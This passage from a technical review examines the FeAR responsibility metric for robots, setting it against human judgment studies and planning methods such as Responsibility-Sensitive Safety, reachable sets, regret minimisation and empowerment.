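People would probably reject those zeros, judging by a study of group decisions. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, asked 50 people to rate voters in clubs of five, where three votes were enough to pass a proposal. For voters who don't influence each other, the measures from earlier sections give each winning voter these values:

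| Vote | Changing that vote alone | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4–1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5–0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

People's ratings fell by only 0.07 points out of 10 for each extra vote, and the average for every type of voter was between 7.6 and 8.3. In a second experiment, again with 50 people, a toy needed three of its five gears to turn, and ratings fell by 0.37 points for each extra gear. These drops are much smaller than any of the three measures would suggest. The results support group FeAR's claim that agents can be responsible for an outcome that none of them could have changed alone, but they don't support dividing that responsibility into ever smaller shares. However, people rated each voter separately, and their ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

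The study's main finding is that people assigned more responsibility to voters who could influence others. Voters who knew that others could see their vote had an average responsibility rating of 8.3, against 7.6 for those who voted independently. In a third experiment, with 50 more people, mentors who had advised other voters averaged 8.3 and independent voters 7.3. Mentors were rated more responsible if the people they advised voted the same way as they did. FeAR assumes that agents act at the same moment, so it can't assign a robot responsibility for making one pedestrian step into another's path.

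An agent's role matters too. Gerstenberg's *Research statement* describes a team task in which everyone but one player failed. Two of those who failed were equally close to having decided the result, so Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be the same for both, but people blamed the one whose success the team needed more.

### Do people count options?

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of options people had. They asked 274 participants to watch over a delivery drone in ten critical situations. Six possible actions appeared each time, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash.

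Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than the others. There were no significant differences between those with two, four and six.

FeAR would change much more gradually. If the AI's baseline is to leave all six actions available, the person's FeAR value for their own conduct falls from 1 with six actions to 0.67 with four, 0.33 with two and 0.17 with one. So people seem to care more about whether they have a real choice than about how many options they have. The right to reject every action didn't amount to a real choice for most of them, since they used it in under 2 percent of decisions.

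However, the AI always removed the least suitable actions. Participants may have felt no loss because they wouldn't have chosen those actions anyway, in which case equal weighting is the problem. Or perhaps any two options are enough to make people feel responsible. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to remove good options in some groups and bad ones in others. They also measured how responsible people felt for their own decisions, and observers may judge differently.

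### Can people's judgments validate a measure?

A defender of FeAR could reply that human judgment is a poor standard of correctness, because people also blame those who couldn't have acted otherwise. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash. In each, a partially automated car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly signals the driver to take over. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The driver is either attentive or distracted. The distraction is short or long, and is either deliberate, such as looking for a podcast, or a wandering mind.

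People rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones on a 100-point scale, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. Neither this perceived ability nor whether the distraction was deliberate significantly affected how responsible they held the driver. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and they rated neither as more responsible when the driver was less able to take over.

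Beckers and colleagues consider this a mismatch between responsibility and ability, and I think most readers would agree that a measure shouldn't copy it.

 

But the people in the study may have been applying a norm. Drivers of such cars have to stay ready to take over, and these drivers didn't take over. FeAR can produce the same unfair result, because its baseline can be an action the agent had no time to carry out. Anyone who dismisses these judgments as unreasonable should also object to such baselines.

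The reply is also more convincing for blame than for causation. Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense that covered law, morality, causation and roles, so their results don't show that people are bad at judging who caused what. George and colleagues already rely on human judgment in the FeAR papers, where they checked FeAR values against their own intuitions about who was being assertive. If those intuitions count as evidence, the judgments of fifty people who didn't design the metric should be stronger evidence.

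None of the three FeAR papers compares the metric with other people's judgments, and no later work seems to have done so. Research on automation offers a precedent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tests whether Douer and Meyer's theoretical measure of the human share of responsibility also predicts what people do. The study calculates a second value from their observed behaviour and treats the responsibility they feel separately.

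A test of FeAR could borrow the paired scenes of Tsirtsis and colleagues. All participants would watch the same robot turn in front of the same pedestrian, so FeAR would be the same for everyone. Half would learn that she nearly always takes the path the robot blocked, and the other half that she almost never does. Within each half, some participants would rate how much the robot restricted what she could do, and the rest would rate how responsible it was for the path she took.

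Her habits would probably affect the ratings of responsibility. If they didn't affect the ratings of restriction, FeAR could still be a good measure of how much choice the robot left her, but "responsibility" would be a misleading name for it. If they also affected the ratings of restriction, people would not be weighting all options equally even when judging restriction alone, and FeAR's defenders would need a moral argument for equal weights instead of an appeal to intuition.

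## Can a measure without a behavioural model guide an agent's next action?

A robot can use FeAR to choose its next action without predicting anyone's behaviour, but only if just one other agent is nearby and the robot plans a single time window ahead. With more agents or more windows, it has to predict what some agents will do.

This follows from the formula, because neither of its two option counts depends on which action the affected agent chooses. If a robot and a pedestrian are alone in a corridor, both counts depend only on what the robot does and on things it can observe, such as walls, positions and speeds. So the robot can score every possible turn before the pedestrian decides what to do.

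A third agent's action affects both counts, so it can change one agent's FeAR on another. In the 2023 intersection example from George and colleagues, agent 1's fast approach has a FeAR of 0.7 on agent 2 if agent 3 crosses and 0.4 if agent 3 stays put. If agent 1 approaches more slowly while agent 3 crosses, its FeAR is 0.3. If a designer allowed only actions with a FeAR below 0.5, agent 1 could approach fast when it expected agent 3 to stay put, but not when it expected agent 3 to cross.

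The prediction can also change which action looks best. In an invented example, a pedestrian has ten options if a robot follows its baseline. A left turn would block three of them and a right turn would block two others, so the right turn looks better. But if a second robot is predicted to arrive and block the same three options as the left turn, the left turn looks better because it would block no further options.

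| First robot's action | Second robot stays away | Second robot arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 7 options left, FeAR 0.30 | 7 options left, FeAR 0 |
| Right turn | 8 options left, FeAR 0.20 | 5 options left, FeAR 0.29 |

The right turn is better if the second robot stays away, but the left turn is better if it arrives, because the pedestrian will then lose those three options anyway.

Even without a prediction, the first robot can determine that the left turn removes at most three of her options and adds none, provided the robots don't collide with each other. But the turn's FeAR could be anything from 0 to 1, because a second robot that blocked her other seven options would leave her only the three that the turn removes. A cautious designer might therefore set a limit on the number of options a move removes instead of on its FeAR.

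Planning further ahead requires predictions even with two agents. If the robot plans three one-second windows, the pedestrian's position at the start of the second depends on what she did in the first. A single three-second window would avoid this, but how the robot and pedestrian react to each other is harder to ignore over a longer window.

FeAR also doesn't predict whether the robot's plan will cause a crash. A turn that removes one of the pedestrian's ten options has a FeAR of only 0.1, but if that option is to walk straight on, she may well take it. The robot needs a separate collision check, which depends on what she will do.

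### Planning among eight agents

George and colleagues (2025) tried FeAR as a planning tool in a near-gridlock of eight agents. Agents 3 to 6 cross each other's paths in a ring. They avoid a gridlock because each one restricts the agent in front and makes room for the one on its right. Agents 1 and 2 move alongside agent 3, while agents 7 and 8 come towards it.

The researchers let agent 3 choose its action and assumed that it predicted the other seven agents' actions correctly. They divided its possible accelerations into a grid, calculated the FeAR of each one on every other agent, and looked for the best action that avoided a collision. Most actions were courteous to some agents and assertive to others, so agent 3 needed a way to combine the seven values. They compared three:

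- Minimise the mean, which weighs gains for some agents against losses for others.
- Minimise the maximum, which protects the worst-affected agent. George and colleagues link this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of fairness.
- Minimise the minimum, which seeks the greatest courtesy towards any one agent.

The chosen action can differ greatly between these rules. An invented case with three pedestrians shows how:

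| Robot's move | FeAR on each pedestrian | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the baseline | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift left | −0.3, −0.3, 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Cut right | −0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The robot drifts left if it minimises the mean, follows its baseline if it minimises the maximum, and cuts right if it minimises the minimum. Cutting right is hard to defend, because two people lose 40 percent of their options so that the third can have more.

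Minimising the maximum seems the fairest of the three, but it could leave the robot stuck. If the baseline is to stay put and every useful move is slightly assertive towards somebody, staying put always has the lowest maximum. FeAR doesn't measure progress towards a destination, so George and colleagues suggest adding FeAR to the quantities that an existing path planner already minimises. Someone would then have to decide how many of a pedestrian's options the robot may take away to make a delivery faster.

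The example shows what agent 3 would choose if all its predictions were right. It doesn't test how well that choice works when the predictions are wrong, which matters more for a robot in a real crowd.

### Limits on what others may do

A planner can prepare for everything others might reasonably do instead of predicting what they will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules that George and colleagues compare with FeAR, works this way. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes a crash rather than one that is never in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to guarantee that it won't be hit.

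Their rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as the rule says one must expect. The car behind speeds up until its driver or computer reacts, then brakes as gently as the rule allows. The gap is safe if the cars still don't collide:

safe gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2c

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The response time is t, and a is the most the car behind may accelerate during that time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b, and c is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

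Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), t is 1 second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 21 metres before it brakes and another 60.5 metres before it stops. The car in front stops within 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The driver behind doesn't need to know whether the car in front will brake. If the gap becomes too short, the driver must start braking within the response time, at rate b or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a driver who does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than c.

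The rule also avoids FeAR's dependence on third agents. A car calculates a separate limit on its own acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest one. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up and brake at the same moment.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) credits this worst-case approach with removing the need to estimate road users' intentions. But the approach still needs a value for c, and c is an assumption about how people brake. Changing only that value in the example gives these gaps:

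| Hardest braking expected | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| No limit | 81.5 m |

If the rule assumes the car in front will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind could be more than 8 metres too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their parameters "induce assumptions on the behavior of road agents". They need some limit on braking, because without one drivers would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to choose reasonable values.

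The limit is both a norm and a forecast. As a norm, it means that a driver who kept a gap of 48.2 metres isn't responsible if the car in front braked harder than anyone had to expect. This doesn't require knowing how often people brake that hard. But the gap keeps the driver safe only if such braking is rare, so a regulator would surely want to look at recordings before choosing the limit. The regulator would only need to know how often people exceed the limit, which takes much less than a full behavioural model.

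The road surface is a further difficulty. Suppose the car behind is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the car in front is on dry road and brakes at 8. With the other values unchanged, the safe gap is 238 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that designing for a single worst case across all conditions would probably produce a car that people don't want to use. It proposes dividing the conditions into small ranges and proving the car safe within each.

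IEEE's Working Group for ADS (automated driving systems) Behavioral Safety also published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model has to consider. The standard doesn't cover errors of prediction and perception, and it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

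The group's later guidance, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to decide which assumptions apply, update them as a scene develops, and find and check the values to use. The group also published a review of research on how road users move. So although the standard replaces predictions of what each driver will do, the people who apply it still need evidence of how drivers generally behave.

### Everywhere a road user could be

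A planner can also set limits on where others might be. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) does this. As George and colleagues describe the method, it uses each road user's reachable set, or every place the road user could be at a given time under certain physical constraints and traffic rules. If a car hits a cyclist within her reachable set, the method assigns more responsibility to the car.

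The method still needs probabilities of behaviour to estimate the risk of each possible collision. A planner could do without them by staying out of every reachable set, but these sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in any direction could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two. The larger circle would fill most corridors, so a robot that had to avoid it would often have to stop.

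Traffic rules make the sets smaller, for example by excluding the wrong side of the road. The planner is then safe only if people obey the rules, which is again an assumption about behaviour.

George and colleagues add that a reachable set contains end positions but not the routes to them. This makes no difference in their continuous version, where each end position corresponds to exactly one acceleration. It would matter if agents could change their acceleration during the window, because two routes might then lead to the same position, and a robot could block one of them without changing the set.

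### Choosing without probabilities

An agent may know what others could do but not how likely each action is. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) shows how an agent can still use responsibility to choose a plan.

In their example, a robot called Anna has five jobs in a shopping centre, such as emptying the bins and cleaning the windows. A customer, Ben, may get in her way. Anna is passively responsible for a failure if she could have prevented it, given what Ben did. Before acting, she considers everything Ben might do and finds the worst responsibility each plan could lead to.

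Parker and colleagues prove that the plans that minimise this worst case are exactly those that minimise Anna's largest possible regret. Regret here is how much worse she did than the best she could have done, given Ben's actions. If all five jobs matter equally, we can measure it by the number of jobs. These figures are invented:

| Anna's plan | Jobs done if Ben keeps clear | Jobs done if Ben gets in the way | Largest regret |
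|---|---|---|---|
| Bins first | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Windows first | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Litter first | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Starting with the bins minimises regret. At worst, Ben gets in the way and Anna does two jobs when she could have done three.

Parker and colleagues also let Anna offer excuses. If she starts with the bins and someone says she should have started with the windows, she can answer that the bins would have been better if Ben had kept clear. She has no such excuse for starting with the litter, because starting with the windows is better whatever Ben does. A plan avoids all inexcusable responsibility if no other plan dominates it, meaning that no other plan is always at least as good and sometimes better. Parker and colleagues prove that there is always at least one plan that meets this condition and minimises regret.

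Anna can follow this rule without probabilities, but it may lead her to a poor choice. If Ben gets in the way 95 percent of the time, starting with the bins gets 2.15 jobs done on average, while starting with the windows gets 3 done. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a plan with a larger worst-case regret may do much better overall, and that "overall" is hard to define without likelihoods. They suggest that, in some applications, it should be enough that no other plan dominates the chosen one. That requirement rules out starting with the litter but doesn't help Anna choose between the bins and the windows.

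We could apply the same rule to the robot that must turn left or right without knowing whether a second robot will arrive. At worst, turning left leaves the pedestrian seven options when she could have had eight, a regret of one. At worst, turning right leaves her five when she could have had seven, a regret of two. Under this rule, the robot would therefore turn left.

But suppose the second robot might also come from the other side and block the same two options that the right turn blocks. The left turn would then leave her five options when the right turn would have left her eight, a regret of three, so the rule selects the right turn. Someone has to decide which possibilities to list, and leaving one out amounts to assuming it won't happen.

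### Agents that keep others' options open

Researchers have also trained agents to increase other agents' options. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes an agent that learns to maximise the number of states another agent can reach in the future, without needing to know that agent's goals. For example, it may learn to open a door without knowing whether the other agent wants to go through. The paper uses three simulated environments in which the other agent's success depends on such help.

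Like FeAR, this approach counts what another agent could do, but it looks further ahead and doesn't compare that count with a norm, so it needs no baseline. It shares FeAR's problem of weighting every possibility equally, since a door to an empty cupboard may add as many reachable states as a door to the street.

Related research uses empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Its original definition is the maximum mutual information between the person's actions and the resulting state, over all ways of choosing those actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a variant called effective empowerment, which uses the mutual information instead of its maximum. Recent assistants that try to help people without modelling their goals use approximations of this variant.

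The measure depends on behaviour in some variants but not in others. Suppose a pedestrian can reliably leave a hall by any of eight exits. The maximum mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, whatever her habits. But the mutual information calculated from what she actually does is 1 bit if she uses two exits equally often and 0 if she always uses the same one. An assistant that maximised this second figure might try to make her vary her route instead of giving her more exits. So an assistant that ignores a person's goals can still depend on a model of their behaviour.

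Helping one person can take options from others, as the title of the 2025 paper suggests. A robot that holds a lift for one passenger keeps people on other floors waiting. If it counts only that passenger's options, it has no reason to release the door. FeAR gives a separate value for each person affected, but someone still has to decide how to combine the values.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the power of many individuals using methods from social choice theory, the study of how to reach collective decisions from individual interests. It avoids estimating what each person wants, because people's goals change and observers can't reliably identify them. However, the AI system needs models of how people behave given their goals and how the world responds to their actions.

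Such a system needs the direction a pedestrian would walk if she wanted to reach the lift, but not the probability that she wants to reach it. This is less than a full prediction of her behaviour, but more than FeAR needs when a robot meets her with no one else around.
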